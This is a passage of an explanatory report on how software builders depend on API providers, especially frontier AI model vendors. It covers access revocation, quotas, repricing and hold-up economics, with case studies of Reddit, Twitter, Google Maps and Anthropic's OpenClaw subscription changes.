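# Developer API Shutdowns and Dependence on Frontier AI Models

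## What builders depend on when they use someone else's API

An application programming interface, or API, lets one company's software use another company's data or services. Shop websites use APIs to take card payments through outside processors, and travel sites use them to show airline fares. The provider is the company that runs the API and decides who may use it and on what terms. A builder is any company, researcher or individual whose product or work depends on the API.

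The social networks Facebook, Twitter and Reddit let outside developers read posts, publish on a user's behalf or sign users in, and many businesses built apps, games and analysis tools that relied on this access. All three companies later withdrew much of it or charged high prices for it, and many of those businesses closed or shrank. Software companies now depend on AI developers in a similar way. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train large models and sell access to them by API, and other companies use them to build coding tools, legal assistants and customer-service software. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, reports that about half the companies in two recent intakes of Y Combinator, an American startup programme, were AI application companies. Most of these AI companies build on models that another company trained.

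### The bargain

A provider opens an API because outsiders will then add to its service at their own expense. A network with good third-party games and phone apps keeps more users than one without them. *The Technicity of Platform Governance* (van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the history of Facebook's APIs from archived developer pages and describes the bargain as access in exchange for control. Facebook exercised that control through the technical specification, the document that lists which data an app can request and which permissions it needs. Facebook could stop apps from collecting something by removing it from the list, and every app that relied on it would then lose that function.

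A builder that uses someone else's API gets something it could not make itself. The maker of a Facebook game got an audience and a map of who knows whom, and the maker of a legal assistant gets a model that only a very rich company can afford to train. In return, the builder gives up control over part of its own product. It also spends money fitting the product to that API, an investment that is worth little elsewhere. This exposes the builder to hold-up, in which a partner worsens the terms once the investment cannot be recovered.

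### One request, from the user to the provider and back

Suppose a small company sells an app that explains rental contracts to tenants. A tenant uploads a lease and asks whether the landlord may raise the rent. The company's server combines the question with the text of the lease and standing instructions about tone and format. It adds the name of the model to use and a key, a secret string that identifies the company's account, then sends everything over the internet to the model's provider.

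The provider's servers first check the API key. If the provider has closed the account or never approved it for that model, the app gets an error instead of an answer. Revocation, the withdrawal of access from a particular builder or class of builders, can take effect at this step within seconds.

Builders also depend on their quota. Providers cap how many requests an account may send per minute, and how many tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A builder over its cap gets error 429, the web's standard reply to too much traffic, and has to wait and try again. A provider that lowers the cap slows the builder's product without cutting it off. Ramzanali and Rajan find this more worrying than open refusal in one respect, because it is harder to detect when the builder sees only an app that hangs.

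The provider's filters may also reject a message that looks like a request for something forbidden, or the model may decline to answer it, while the builder's other requests still go through.

The request then reaches a model, and the provider decides which one. The builder supplies a name but cannot inspect what runs under it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) draws on OpenAI's public documents and finds that the company presents GPT-5 as a system of parts: a fast model, a slower one that reasons at greater length, and a router that chooses between them based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needs and what the user has asked for. The router belongs mainly to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and builders who use the API ordinarily pick a model by name, but it shows how much a provider can rearrange behind one label. The lease app could give different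 answers from one day to the next even if the builder changed nothing.

Finally, the model generates its answer token by token, and the provider returns the text and bills the builder for the tokens that went in and came out. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists prices on 17 July 2026 from $4.25 per million output tokens for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If the lease app writes 2,000 tokens per answer and serves 10,000 tenants a day, its output costs $85 a day at the lowest price and $1,000 at the highest, before any charge for reading the leases. PitchBook's analysts add that the list price is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, because when software calls a model many times and sometimes fails, most of its cost comes from the repeated calls. Repricing, a change in what access costs, can therefore result from a new price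 list, a lower limit, or a model that uses more tokens for the same job.

The provider has all of this power because the lease company never holds the model. A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set in training, that determine its output. The provider of a gated model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through access the provider grants. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them without the developer's continuing consent, so the developer cannot cancel a key or lower a quota. A builder who rents machines to run the model still depends on the company that owns them. Licences can matter too. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Meta requires heavy users of its Llama models to sign agreements, which it could in theory use to treat customers differently. Frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, are mostly gated, and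 open-weight models trail them by some months.

### Four routes to a gated model, and who can close them

The simplest way to use a provider's API is to contract with the provider directly. The builder opens an account, accepts the provider's terms and pays for what it uses, and the provider can close the account. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports on the filing that Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. About 80 percent of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by consumption, and many of their contracts also let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to move large customers into multi-year deals that they cannot cancel, with a minimum spend in exchange for cheaper tokens.

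Many builders instead buy from a cloud company, which rents out computing power and resells models alongside it. Amazon offers its cloud customers Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through its Bedrock service (Fortune, 2026). Sales through Amazon and Google grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024, according to 龙玥 (2026) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report on Anthropic's IPO filing. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, gives 47 percent for 2025 and 48 percent for January to September 2026.

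Two companies can cut off a builder who buys a model through a cloud provider. The cloud company can drop the model or the customer, and the model's developer can withdraw the model from the cloud. A builder who buys through Amazon is also still subject to Anthropic's pricing. Anthropic books the full value of these sales as its own revenue on the ground that it sets the price and delivers the service, and the clouds keep roughly 16 cents of each dollar, by 龙玥's account. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power, collect money from its customers and sell competing models, so the builder depends on continued cooperation between rivals. Anthropic warned investors that the clouds can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could influence how they allocate computing power and which products they promote.

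On the third route, the user supplies the API key. The tenant, or more realistically a programmer using a coding tool, opens an account with the provider, gets a key and pastes it into the builder's software. The user then pays the provider for tokens and the builder only for the software. The provider can cancel the user's key, and it can try to recognise and block traffic from the builder's program, but it can no longer stop the product by closing the builder's own account. This protects the builder but makes the product less convenient, because each customer has to manage a second account and a second bill.

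The last route is a consumer subscription. Providers sell flat-price monthly plans for their own apps; in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Willison (2026) reports paying Anthropic and OpenAI $100 a month each in May 2026. Some outside programs sign in with a user's subscription and send their work through it, so heavy users pay a flat fee for work that the API would bill by usage. The provider bears the difference and has good reason to close this route, which it can do by changing what its login accepts. Ramzanali and Rajan cite a January 2026 press report on Anthropic's crackdown on unauthorised use of Claude by such "harnesses", programs that wrap around a model and direct its work.

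A provider can cut off a builder's customers as well as the builder. Ramzanali and Rajan recount that Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and an Anthropic competitor, from using Claude inside Cursor, a code editor that runs on models from several companies. Cursor kept its own access to Claude but could no longer offer its full product to xAI.

### How much of the spending goes to a few companies

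Most writers cite estimates from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo's *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) puts business spending on model APIs at $12.5 billion for that year, with 40 percent going to Anthropic, 27 percent to OpenAI and 21 percent to Google. (Ramzanali and Rajan give $37 billion as the size of this market, but that is Menlo's total for generative AI of every kind.) The shares come from a survey that asked about 500 American decision-makers how they split their AI work among models, with replies weighted by scale. At least one of these figures is too high, because 40 percent of $12.5 billion is $5 billion, while Anthropic's filing shows 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion from all its products (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A survey by another venture firm, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected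 winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, gives OpenAI about 56 percent of what large companies spend on models. The surveys differ on who leads, but both show very few companies taking most of the money. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports a 2026 count by the news site The Information in which Anthropic and OpenAI took about 89 percent of revenue among 34 AI startups, up 4.5 points in six months. That count leaves out Google and mixes subscriptions with API sales. Spending is growing too quickly for forecasters to keep up. In July 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast $23.4 billion of spending on general-purpose generative models for the whole year, yet Anthropic alone had already sold $13.1 billion of metered use to businesses by the end of June. Menlo's *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI of all kinds, which covers much more than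 APIs, at $177 billion, more than four times the year before.

### Where a model API differs from a social-media API

Most of the experience of losing API access comes from social media, and in three respects it may be a poor guide.

Each model call shares scarce, expensive chips with other customers' calls for seconds or minutes, and leaves less room for them. A social network that sends an app a list of posts copies data it already has, at very small cost. Model providers therefore have a reason to set limits or charge by the token that Facebook largely lacked. But serving customers can account for a small part of a provider's spending on computing. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. It spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. When a provider tightens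 limits because it is short of chips, the shortage can be real and still reflect its choice about how many chips go to customers.

Rival models can partly replace one another, whereas an app that lost access to Twitter's posts could not get them elsewhere. Models from different companies all take in text and return text, and buyers do switch. According to Menlo, OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40. CIO Dive reported that Ramp, a payments company, found in April 2026 that over a third of its clients paid for Claude and 32 percent for OpenAI's products, and that Anthropic's customer count among them had quadrupled in a year. Many companies use two suppliers at once. a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which roughly 85 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least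 about 40 percent used both.

These numbers describe the market as a whole, and a given builder may find switching much harder. Its switching cost is the work of rewriting instructions it tuned to one model and testing the results again, plus any loss in quality. The spread of prices also suggests that switching is hard, since few customers would pay $50 for something they could replace with a $4.25 product. Ramzanali and Rajan further object that even if the lead passes from one company to another every few months, each company may have a monopolist's power while it leads, and a startup can fail in that time. Their argument depends on how far ahead the leader is and for how long, and on whether the builder's customers would notice if it used the second-best model.

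The model itself may also be dangerous to supply. With social network APIs, the danger was that they exposed personal data. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, in part because its APIs had given outside developers data about users' friends, as van der Vlist and colleagues recall. A model API supplies a capability, and a model that finds software flaws for a security firm can also find them for a thief. Even Ramzanali and Rajan, who want the law to stop providers from playing favourites, consider it legitimate to deny service to terrorists and criminal groups. The contrast with social networks is partly one of degree, since Facebook also cited user protection as a reason for closing access. But a model provider's refusal is harder for a builder to contest, because the provider usually knows more than anyone else about what its model can do and often sells a competing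 product. A builder who sees only the refusal will struggle to tell whether the provider is being cautious or blocking a competitor.

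## Why providers open access and later tighten it

A provider may tighten access because it needs builders less than it did when its service was new, even if it has no safety worry or particular competitor in mind. Once users have arrived and builders have built their products around the API, the provider can raise its price or narrow its terms without many leaving.

### What a provider gains by opening

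In 2002 Amazon released an API that let other websites show its product listings, and more than 25,000 people used it in the first year. By 2013 outside sellers accounted for roughly 40 percent of sales on Amazon's marketplace. Amazon has also used its partners' sales data to start selling 3 percent of their best-selling products itself. *How APIs Create Growth by Inverting the Firm* (Benzell, Hersh and Van Alstyne, 2023) presents this history as an example of a company that lets outsiders create much of the value and takes a share of it.

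The three economists also measured the gain. They used a public directory to find listed American companies that had opened an API to outsiders, and compared their market value with that of similar companies that had not. Companies with a public API grew 12.9 percent more than the others within two years and 38.7 percent more over 16 years. Companies that used APIs only internally had no significant gain. Among those with public APIs, growth was fastest where the most outside developers had joined, which suggests that these developers produced the gain.

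MuleSoft and Apigee, which sell software for running APIs, paid for part of this research. The companies that opened APIs were also unusual. In the 2021 draft, Benzell and colleagues warn that Google, Amazon and eBay had a head start in programming talent and might have outgrown the market without APIs. The 38.7 percent gain came from well-placed companies, so a typical company should expect less.

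Open APIs also carry security risks. Benzell and colleagues found that companies suffered more hacks in the years after opening a public API. Google shut down its social network Google+ after revealing that its APIs had exposed the private data of more than 52 million users. A provider can therefore have a good reason to close an API even if it isn't trying to exploit anyone.

### The hold-up problem

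Economists developed the theory of hold-up using examples from much older industries. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) describe a printing press that its owner installs for a publisher. The press costs the owner $4,000 a day, spread over its working life, plus $1,500 a day to run. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, just enough for the owner to break even. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500.

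Once the press is installed, the publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just above $3,500. The owner will accept because nobody else offers more. Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi rent, meaning the part of an investor's return that a partner can take because the investor has no better alternative.

Initial competition among providers does not prevent this. The economist Oliver Williamson wrote in 1975 about the opportunism that arises when an investor has many possible partners before a deal and few after it. Ten companies might offer equally good models on the day a builder chooses one. A year later, the builder has tuned its instructions and tests to that model and promised its customers a certain quality, so the other nine no longer suit it as well.

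The press owner can also exploit the publisher, because a newspaper cannot wait for another press. The owner can demand more money by claiming breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which the publisher would struggle to disprove in court. A builder has the same trouble checking a provider's claim that a chip shortage forced it to lower its limits. Only a very large builder can pressure the provider in return by threatening to move its traffic elsewhere.

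One remedy is for a single company to own both sides. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers generally do not, because books are less urgent and can be printed anywhere in the country. Few builders can copy the newspapers, since a frontier model costs far more than a press. The usual substitute is a long-term contract, but nobody can foresee every dispute, and going to court is slow and expensive. Some builders obtain a notice period, which gives them time to leave but doesn't make leaving cheaper. Companies therefore rely heavily on reputation, because a partner that behaves badly loses future business.

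Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore later explained that gaps in a contract favour the owner of the asset, because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. The other party expects to give up part of its gains whenever a gap forces a renegotiation, so it invests less from the start. The provider of a gated model owns the weights and decides how quickly the model answers and which version runs, unless a contract settles these matters.

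### A worked example

Suppose a builder's product will earn V = 100 over its life, before model access fees. The builder must first spend I = 60, which it cannot recover, to integrate one provider's model. A rival model would do the same job for p = 20, but switching after integration would cost the builder a further s in rewriting, testing and lost customers.

Before it integrates, the builder can make the two providers compete and need not pay more than 20. Afterwards it can stay and keep 100 minus the fee, or switch and keep 100 − 20 − s. It will stay as long as the fee is no higher than 20 + s, so the provider can charge up to p + s. The fee also cannot exceed 100, or the builder would close the product. The 60 does not affect this decision, because the builder has lost it either way.

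A builder that sees this coming will integrate only if V − I − (p + s) is at least zero. Rearranged, the condition is

s ≤ V − p − I = 100 − 20 − 60 = 20.

The table shows outcomes on either side of the threshold, first with no limit on the fee and then with a binding promise to charge no more than 30.

| Switching loss s | Cap on the fee | Highest fee after integration | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
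| 50 | none | 70 | −30 |
| 10 | none | 30 | 10 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

If s = 50 and there is no cap, a careful builder never starts, so the provider earns nothing and customers miss out on a product that would have made a profit of 20 at the rival's price. A careless builder integrates and then pays a fee of 70, because that leaves it with 30 and closing would leave it with nothing. If s = 10, the provider can still take half of the 20 the builder would otherwise have made, but the product survives.

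The provider may be able to take only part of the switching loss. If bargaining gives it half, the fee at s = 50 is 45 and the builder loses 5. The threshold then rises from 20 to 40. Builders can also spend money to make switching easier. If the provider can take the full switching loss, and this builder could cut that loss from 50 to 10 by designing its product to run on either model, the extra work would be worth up to 10, the builder's whole profit at s = 10. Klein and colleagues count such precautions as a cost of hold-up, because companies pay for standby capacity that they would not need if they could trust each other.

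The cap also helps the provider, which collects 30 from the builder with s = 50 instead of nothing. Any cap up to 40 would let this builder at least break even. A cap of 30 changes nothing for the builder with s = 10, because the threat of switching already holds the fee to that level.

A provider can keep its promise to cap the fee and still lower the builder's usage limits or substitute a weaker model. Suppose this reduces the product's earnings from 100 to 75. The builder keeps 45 after paying its fee, more than the 30 it would have after switching, so it stays but loses 15 on the whole venture.

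Without a price cap, a provider may still hold its price down to attract new builders. Suppose it charges each builder 20, serving one costs it 10, and it has 100 integrated builders who would each lose 50 by switching. Raising the fee to 70 would bring in an extra 5,000 from them. The provider would lose a margin of 10 on each newcomer the increase scares off, so the increase pays unless it deters more than 500. Raising the price therefore makes more sense for a provider with many builders and few prospects. Reddit, for example, was 17 years old when it announced in 2023 that it would charge app makers for access that had been free. Business spending on AI is still multiplying each year, which gives model providers a strong reason for restraint while the growth lasts.

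### Why a provider might treat builders well

*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) examines an argument, called internalizing complementary efficiencies, that a provider will usually protect builders out of self-interest, even if it is a monopolist. Complements are products that make each other more valuable, like consoles and games. In the paper's example, competing game makers produce a selection that makes a console worth $100 to each buyer. If the console maker took over the games business, the selection would get worse and the console would be worth only $70, so the company would have to cut its price by $30 or sell fewer consoles. If it could make only $20 per user on games, it would lose money by taking over, so it leaves the game makers alone.

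The argument fits AI models quite well. A provider that charges by the token earns more when a builder finds a new use for its model, without having to think of the use or find the customers itself.

A provider can follow this logic and still put builders out of business. If the console maker could earn $40 per user by selling games itself, $10 more than it makes by leaving them to others, it would take over the games business. Farrell and Weiser acknowledge that this is an overall gain only if the excluded game makers were earning no more than $10 per user in profit, and the console maker has no reason to take those profits into account.

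The example also assumes that buyers know what games will cost when they decide what to pay for the console, so high game prices immediately hurt the console maker. A builder that has already integrated has made its decision, so a provider that mistreats it loses only builders that have yet to choose. The two theories' predictions therefore differ mainly because they weight future builders differently.

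### When the provider gains by closing anyway

Farrell and Weiser describe eight kinds of case in which the argument fails, one of which includes hold-up. A provider may refuse access until an inventor licenses an invention to it cheaply. The inventor may give in, and the product may reach customers, but other inventors then have less reason to invent.

A complement can also turn into a threat. Netscape's web browser made Microsoft's Windows more useful in the 1990s, but programs written for the browser could have run on any operating system, so Microsoft set out to undermine Netscape. A code editor that runs on several companies' models poses a similar threat to those companies, because its users care less about which model is underneath. The editor's developer may also join a rival. In 2025, Anthropic cut back the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy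 Windsurf.

Providers also restrict access to protect their pricing. A cable company that lets customers stream video over its internet service makes that service more attractive but makes it harder to charge extra for premium channels. Model providers face the same problem when outside programs send heavy work through a flat monthly subscription instead of the metered API.

A regulator's price limit can also give a provider a motive to restrict access. Farrell and Weiser call this Baxter's Law, after the official who oversaw the break-up of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Regulators held down the price of AT&T's local service, so the company looked for profit in telephones and other equipment, where it kept competitors off its network and charged inflated prices. A monopolist that overcharges for a complement usually loses sales of its main product, but those losses matter less when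 the main product already sells below the price the company would choose. Similarly, a provider in the worked example that cannot raise its fee above 30 has more reason to launch its own version of the builder's product and give that version better access. A cap would therefore protect builders better if it came with a rule against favouring the provider's own products.

Farrell and Weiser's point about option value best explains why a provider might open its API in good faith and close it later. Suppose a provider can earn $10 per customer by supplying all the applications itself, and thinks customers are equally likely to value an open market in applications at $6 or $12. Its best plan is to open the API and find out. It stays open if the value turns out to be $12 and closes to earn $10 if the value is $6, for an average of $11 per customer.

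If the law forbids the provider to close again, opening yields only $9 on average, so the provider never opens. This is a serious objection to laws that punish a company for closing an API. But the calculation leaves out the money builders spend on integration while the provider runs its experiment. If their losses are large enough, the experiment is no longer the best plan overall. A provider that paid part of those losses would have a better reason to warn builders that access might not last.

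Some providers misjudge their own interests. In the early 1980s Apple kept its operating system for its own computers, while Microsoft licensed a system that many people thought inferior and won most of the market. Farrell and Weiser conclude that such mistakes make competition between providers more important, because it lets customers escape a provider's mistakes as well as its greed.

### What builders and investors did

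The best evidence on builders comes from a case in which the provider kept access open but began to compete with them. In *Competing with the platform*, Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi (2024) studied Apple's release of Files, a document management app announced in June 2017 and built into the iPhone's software that September. They used text matching to find the 100 existing apps whose descriptions were most like that of Files, then compared them with similar apps in the same category from December 2016 to January 2018. The matched sample contained 17,894 apps.

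Developers who sold only through Apple's store increased their monthly updates to the affected apps by 126 percent relative to the comparison group. Developers who also had apps in Google's store did not update the affected iPhone apps more often, and were 14 percent less likely to keep them available. They moved their effort to Google's store, where their updates rose by 83 percent. One of them told the researchers that when Files came out it was clear the app was "not worth it anymore".

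A developer with apps in both stores has already learned the second system, so its switching loss is low. Developers who knew only Apple's system faced a high switching loss, and they stayed and invested more, much as the integrated builder in the worked example keeps paying a higher fee. Their extra updates show effort, but could mean either that they were adapting well or that they were desperate. The study ends four months after Files appeared and does not measure their income. It does show that developers respond differently to a provider's entry than to another competitor's, since they hardly reacted when Microsoft and SanDisk released competing apps.

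Other researchers found that outside companies more often pulled back. Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi cite Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu's finding that outside sellers became less active after Amazon entered their product lines. Wen Wen and Zhu found that developers who merely feared Google's entry into their part of the Android store put less work into the threatened apps and raised their prices, apparently to earn what they could before Google entered.

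Investors may also pull back. *Kill Zone* (Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales, 2020) tests the complaint of some venture capitalists that nobody will fund a start-up close to a dominant platform's business. The prospect of selling to Facebook or Google should attract founders, but the paper argues that its effect on early users matters more. Users who expect Facebook to buy a new service have little reason to learn it now, and without early users the start-up is worth less, even to Facebook.

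In the three years after Facebook or Google bought a start-up, venture investment in similar companies fell by more than 40 percent and the number of deals by more than 20 percent. After other software acquisitions, investment in similar companies rose by more than 40 percent. The result held when the economists left out the closest substitutes, which founders might have created only to sell to the same buyer. But there were few large acquisitions to study, and the economists call their evidence only suggestive. It supports the idea that investors avoid a dominant company's territory, but it concerns purchases of start-ups and has no direct bearing on API access.

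There is little direct evidence on how API restrictions affect builders. The closest study is by Benzell and colleagues, who checked what had happened to the 40 APIs that connected the most other services. One had shut down, two had been replaced by similar APIs, and five had lost significant functions. They used these changes to test whether an API's position in the network affects its owner's market value, and found that it does. They did not measure what happened to the apps that had relied on these eight APIs. Their data, like those on Files and the kill zone, date from before businesses widely adopted language models. A builder that loses access to one model can usually buy access to another, so it may lose less than a developer shut out of Apple's store.

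## When the price changes

A provider that raises its price leaves the API open to anyone who can pay, but a high enough price can still put a builder out of business. Providers usually say they are recovering their costs. To judge that claim without seeing the provider's accounts, builders can compare the new price with what similar services charge and check whether it rises with the kind of use that costs the provider money. If the provider blames a shortage, they can watch whether it relaxes the terms once the shortage ends.

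The length of notice is also evidence of why a provider is raising its price. A provider planning a hold-up gains from surprise, while one that only wants to cover its costs gains little from it. Long notice gives builders time to prepare a move, which lowers s, the switching loss that the provider can add to a rival's price p.

### Reddit and Apollo

Reddit announced its API charges in April 2023. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that AI companies were training models on Reddit's posts and should pay for them. Independent app makers then learned that they would have to pay too, including Christian Selig, the sole developer of Apollo, a popular iPhone app for reading Reddit. *Reddit to Charge for API* (Tsai, 2023) quotes a post in which Selig wrote that Reddit had promised a reasonable price "based in reality".

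At the end of May, Reddit told Selig the price would be $0.24 per 1,000 calls, or $12,000 for 50 million. Apollo had made 7 billion calls the month before, according to Engadget's *Reddit app developer says the site's new API rules will cost him*. The estimate follows directly:

7,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year.

Huffman disputed the estimate, saying the price came to less than $1 per user per month for a typical third-party app, according to a copy of his post shared by LvxferreM. One dollar buys about 4,170 calls, or 139 a day, so the claim holds for any app whose average user makes fewer calls than that. But Apollo was free to use, with an optional paid tier, and Selig had about a month to find the money before charges began on 1 July. Tech Monitor reported that Reddit told developers it would not negotiate the price for commercial apps,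 though it could delay the charges for some of them.

The developers of Apollo, Reddit is Fun and Sync announced that they would close the apps before the new price took effect. The apps' users included many of the volunteer moderators who run subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. On 12 June moderators began locking their subreddits in protest, most planning to reopen within 48 hours. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* counted 7,000 locked subreddits and suggested giving developers more time to wind down or adapt as a compromise. Fortune (2023) later put the number at nearly 9,000, but Reddit did not lower the price.

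Reddit kept its API free for apps that made no more than 100 queries a minute with a user login, or 10 without one, and said that 98 percent of apps would pay nothing. Moderators' tools and bots also stayed free, as did some non-commercial apps for blind users and others with accessibility needs, including RedReader and Dystopia, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*.

Reddit's spokesman, Tim Rathschmidt, told BNN Bloomberg that the company spent millions on hosting and had set a price comparable to its own costs. That is hard to believe if "costs" means computing. Apollo paid Imgur, an image-sharing site that Selig considered similar in size to Reddit, $166 for 50 million calls, about one seventy-second of Reddit's price for the same number. One customer's rate at one supplier is weak evidence, but the gap is very wide. The exemptions also suggest that Reddit's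 price did not reflect computing costs, since a call from a moderator's bot costs as much to answer as a similar call from Apollo.

Reddit may have meant its opportunity cost, which is what it gave up by letting people read Reddit through someone else's app. Selig described the $20 million that way in a phone call with Reddit, and he published the transcript. Reddit had some reason to charge for lost advertising, because Apollo's users relied on its servers without seeing its ads. But the price drove out three well-known apps, and Reddit collects nothing from an app that closes. It either misjudged what they could pay or expected to gain more when their users moved to the official app.

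Reddit was also preparing to sell shares to the public (Michigan Public, 2023), and investors would want to see more revenue. By early 2024 it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. But Reddit could have charged AI companies for training data without charging Apollo. It had already written separate terms for accessibility apps and could have done the same for other apps that only displayed posts to readers.

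### Twitter's paid tiers

Reddit had an example to follow in Twitter, which announced the end of free access to its API in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Twitter published new tiers on 29 March and gave developers until 29 April at the latest to move. The new free tier let an app post 1,500 tweets a month but read none, according to Gizmodo. The table gives the cost of reading tweets on three paid plans, with figures from Gizmodo for Basic and from BetaNews' *New pricing for Twitter API access is astonishingly expensive* for the two enterprise packages.

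| Plan | Price per month | Tweets readable per month | Price per 1,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 | $10.00 |
| Enterprise, small | $42,000 | 50 million | $0.84 |
| Enterprise, medium | $125,000 | 100 million | $1.25 |

Developers could previously read up to 2 million tweets a month for free, BNN Bloomberg reported. A developer who still needed that many would have had to pay $504,000 a year for the small enterprise package, since the Basic plan covered only 10,000 a month. Twitter later added a $5,000 plan, which was still too expensive for most small developers and for academic researchers.

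The new prices do not seem to reflect Twitter's costs. Each tweet cost 49 percent more in the medium package than in the small one, although copying more data should not make each item more expensive to copy. A seller might set prices this way if it believed that customers who needed the most data could pay the most, although the bigger package may have included other services. Musk said the charges were needed to stop automated spam. A fee does raise a spammer's costs, but Twitter kept posting free up to a limit and charged for reading, which spammers need less.

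Builders also had little time to plan. Rep. Trahan's office published a congressional letter complaining that Twitter had not given a firm start date for the new API. As with Reddit, no rival sold the same posts, so Twitter could charge as much as builders could afford.

### Google Maps

Google's 2018 price increase for its mapping service was steep too, but its customers had alternatives. Websites use the Google Maps API to show a shop's location on a map or to turn an address into coordinates. Until that July, a site could load 25,000 maps a day for free, and each further 1,000 cost $0.50. Google then raised the price to $7 per 1,000 and cut the free allowance to a monthly credit of $200, enough for about 28,000 loads, according to *Google Maps increases prices with July 16th 2018*, written for users of the mapping plug-in Maps Marker Pro. A site with 100,000 map loads a month, spread evenly,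 went from paying nothing to paying $500 a month.

The credit covered small sites, and Google estimated that most customers would stay within it. These customers still had to register a credit card, and a site without a valid key got a low-resolution map marked "for development purposes only". Geoawesomeness' *Insane, shocking, outrageous* reported an average increase of more than 1,400 percent among developers who complained. In an extreme case, a New Zealand transit agency's bill rose from $1,000 to $30,000 a month, according to *Websites scramble for alternatives as Google Maps shakedown takes effect*, a post by a Daily Kos member.

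Google's costs almost certainly did not rise fourteenfold in a few weeks. The old price may have been below cost, or the new one far above it, and outsiders could not tell which. But other companies also sold maps, some based on OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. These maps could show a shop's location just as well, so a website that disliked Google's price could switch by rewriting some code instead of closing. No one appears to have counted how many sites switched, and the estimate that most would pay nothing was Google's own forecast.

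Google also phased the change in. According to Korem's *The New Google Maps Platform Guide*, it announced the new prices in early May, applied them on 16 July, and gave credits until 16 September that covered the increase, based on each customer's use in March. In *Important update for customers who used Maps JavaScript API services in 2016*, Google promised further credits from late November to January for some customers facing higher bills. Builders therefore had at least four months to leave before paying more. Google repriced the service again in March 2025, when it replaced the $200 credit with a separate free allowance for each kind of request. In Google's example, an Indian customer looking up 90,000 addresses a month went from paying nothing to paying for 20,000 of them.

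### Why AI bills rise while tokens get cheaper

Model providers have mostly cut the price of a given level of ability. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. *Claude突然白送500刀* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's plans, lists October 2026 prices of $20 for Opus 5.5, a far stronger model than GPT-4, and $0.50 for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest. The most capable models can still cost more than these.

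But the number of tokens that customers use has grown quickly, mainly because of software agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) contrasts a person who sends dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day with a coding agent that can make thousands of requests. ServiceNow and Uber had used up their annual token budgets by May.

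Agents also use more tokens per step as they work. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent sends the whole history of the task each time. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 2,000 × n(n + 1) ÷ 2 tokens over a task of n steps. Ten steps come to 110,000 tokens, and a hundred steps come to 10.1 million. At $3 per million input tokens, the April 2026 price of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the input costs $0.33 for the ten-step task and $30.30 for the hundred-step task. Even if the price fell by 90 percent, the longer task would cost about nine times as much as the shorter one did at the original price.

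Prompt caching reduces the cost of processing the same text repeatedly. Providers store the processed beginning of a conversation and charge less to reuse it. The saving depends on how developers write their software, because a small change near the start of the text can make the stored copy unusable. Two programs that do the same job can therefore place very different loads on the provider.

### OpenClaw and the flat subscription

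A flat subscription hides these differences until someone automates the work. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run all day, answering messages, browsing the web and writing code. Its Austrian creator, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025, and many people connected it to Claude subscriptions costing $20 to $200 a month. The German technology magazine c't spent $109.55 on tokens in one day when it tested OpenClaw through the API with Anthropic's Opus model, according to Heise's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*. Anthropic put the average for a professional developer using Claude Code, its own coding agent, at $6 a day. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst with a heavy but more ordinary workload reported bills of $25 to $50 a day. (The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown*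 (2026) gives $1,000 to $5,000, far above either of these bills.)

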